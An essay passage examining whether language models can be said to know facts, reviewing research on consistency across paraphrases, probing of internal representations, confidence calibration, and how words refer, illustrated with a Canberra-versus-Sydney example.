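If knowing means answering reliably, a birdwatcher who identifies sparrows correctly every time knows a sparrow, even if she can't explain how she does it. This standard is harder to apply to language models because a high score may come from the wording of the test. Bender and Koller report that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but that its accuracy fell to chance when researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer.

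Language models can also be inconsistent about facts. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and similar models on 38 relations, such as which company made a product, using 328 sentence patterns in all. Every model's consistency was poor, though it varied a lot between relations. A model might complete one sentence with the right name and a paraphrase with a wrong one. These models were small by current standards, so the result is better evidence of what to test than of how often a model would fail today.

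Millière and Buckner note that even models that could solve advanced mathematical problems failed on variations of the old riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. They also warn that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of Ds, for example, had more to do with how it received the word than with whether it could count.

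### Usable representations

A representation has to carry information about something, and the system has to use that information. Millière and Buckner illustrate both conditions with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", because the subject "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A probe can test whether the activations record that the subject is plural. If erasing this information makes the model produce the wrong verb, the model was using it.

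The same methods can distinguish a mistaken representation from a missing one. Suppose the model writes "is" where "are" is correct. If the probe reads "singular" from the activations, and changing only that encoding makes the model write "are", then the model had represented the subject wrongly. Philosophers care about this because a state that can never be wrong doesn't represent anything. If a frog's brain reacts to both flies and bees, it has mistaken a bee for a fly only if the reaction is supposed to represent flies. Millière and Buckner say that a history of selection, by evolution or by training, could determine what a state is supposed to represent.

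A model can also contain information that it doesn't put into words. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer to a question with every wrong one and calculating how often the right one got the higher score. Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, so if the right answer scores higher in five of them, the model's knowledge of that fact is about 0.83.

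Researchers scored possible answers in two ways, using the probabilities the model gave them and using the model's internal activations. In three models with downloadable weights, the internal scores showed more knowledge than the probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases the internal scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, but the model didn't write a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

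This is stronger evidence that the fact was present in the model than that the model could use it, because the information had no visible effect on what the model wrote. Saying that the model knew the fact but couldn't express it may therefore claim too much.

Internal measures of truth can mislead as well. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably detected something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore argue that before we call an internal state a belief, it should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other beliefs, be readable in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model writes.

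### Confidence and reasons

A lucky guess isn't knowledge on most accounts, so it matters whether a model can tell its guesses from its better answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that their own answers were true. Large models did this fairly well, and they did better when they first saw several of their own attempts at the question.

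Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. The predictions partly generalised to new kinds of tasks but were less well calibrated there. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included a relevant document. This partly meets the sceptic's demand about belief, since the model's confidence responded to evidence, although the evidence was more text.

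Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street (2025) doubt anyone can yet measure a model's confidence properly. If you ask the model how sure it is, the reply is itself text that can change at random between attempts. If you count how often it repeats an answer, the result depends on the temperature, which the user can set. Token probabilities apply to words rather than claims. A model might begin its answer with "Paris" 60% of the time and "The" 30% of the time, and both could begin sentences that make the same true claim.

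Justification also involves reasons. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something, a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. Current models often write out reasons, but the written steps may not have produced the answer. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the validity of the steps was surprisingly weakly related to whether the answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical steps.

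Computer-checked proofs don't have this problem. Such a proof gives us an excellent reason to believe a theorem, whatever went on inside the model that wrote the proof. But it still doesn't show whether the model believed the theorem for that reason, or believed it at all.

Some philosophers require much less and count a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it. Anyone who accepts this will again judge most cases by reliability.

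### Words and things

The octopus seems to lack any link between the word "coconut" and coconuts. Millière and Buckner split the ability to use words into two parts. The inferential part is the ability to relate words to other words, as in giving definitions, paraphrasing and drawing conclusions. The referential part is the ability to relate words to things, as in pointing out a chair or fetching a hammer when asked. A text-only model can be very good at the inferential part, and the octopus story is mainly about the referential part.

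But people often refer to things they couldn't point out. Someone who has only heard that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still ask a question about him. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, this works because the name has passed from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to Feynman. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, since the people who wrote its training text were part of such chains.

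Kripke added that each speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. People disagree about whether a model can intend anything. In the survey by Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design can substitute for the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that passing on a name doesn't require an intention at all. Both arguments have trouble explaining new names. If a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names one of its parts, no earlier speaker can have determined what that name refers to.

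Another approach is to deny that meaning is mainly about reference. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings although there is nothing to point to, and Piantadosi and Hill argue that such meanings come from a concept's relations to other concepts, which text is full of. This argument is more convincing for abstract words like "justice" than for words for physical objects, like "coconut".

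Post-training may link a model to the world in a different way. Mollo and Millière argue that training a model on people's preferences selects its internal states partly for helping it give accurate answers about the world. Those states would then have the function of representing the world, even if the model has no camera. The argument depends on whether raters reward accuracy or only what looks accurate to them.

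Some systems now meet the octopus objection more directly, because they take images as input and can answer questions about them. Bender and Koller had said that a model trained on text and unrelated photographs couldn't answer such questions, for instance how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They also said that data connecting words with pictures could supply some of the missing meaning, so the success of these systems doesn't contradict them. But their argument no longer describes many of the systems people use.

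### One question in two wordings

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" whenever someone asks for the capital of Australia, but answers "Sydney" when someone asks which city is the seat of Australia's federal government. Does it know what the capital is?

If knowing means answering reliably, we should test the model with more wordings of the question. Most people would still say that a model knows the answer if it gets 97 out of 100 wordings right, even though it has a blind spot. But a model that succeeds only when the question uses the word "capital" has something closer to a memorised phrase.

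If knowing means having a usable representation, we should look at the model's activations while it writes "Sydney". They might contain the information that Canberra is the seat of government, even though the model ends up naming the more famous city. In that case, strengthening that information should correct the answer. If the activations don't contain it, the model has learned the fact only in one wording, much as models affected by the reversal curse learn a fact only in one order.

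A useful test for justified belief is to show the model both of its answers. It might withdraw "Sydney", explain that the capital is where the government sits, and keep "Canberra" when challenged. It might instead defend both answers with equal confidence. A person who defended both would seem to have no settled belief, and consistency is one of the conditions Herrmann and Levinstein set for models.

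A model's words can refer to things even when its answer is wrong. If it says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that answer can be false only if its words refer to something. So we can use this account to decide whether the model's answers are about anything, but we need one of the others to decide whether it knows the capital.

Each account leaves one question for experiments and another for whoever is using the word.

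| Account | A question about evidence | A question about the word "know" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable true answers | How many of 100 wordings does the model get right? | How many does it have to get right? |
| Usable representation | Is "Canberra" in the activations when the model writes "Sydney"? | Does information count if the model doesn't use it? |
| Justified belief | Does the model withdraw "Sydney" when it sees both answers? | Does a knower have to hold its belief for reasons? |
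| Words connected to things | What links the model's use of "Canberra" to the city? | Is a link through other people's words enough? |

Two people could agree on every answer in the middle column and still disagree about whether the model knows the capital. They would predict the same behaviour from it, so more tests wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Most real disputes aren't only about words. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, denies that the question is just semantics, because people who say that AI can't really think usually go on to conclude that it won't discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so can't be very dangerous. Those are predictions, and evidence can count against them whatever anyone means by "think" or "know". A sceptic who expected that no such system could discover anything new has had to explain the 3-SAT algorithm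 that Claude found, but one who says only that Claude found it without knowing anything has made no prediction that the algorithm could refute.
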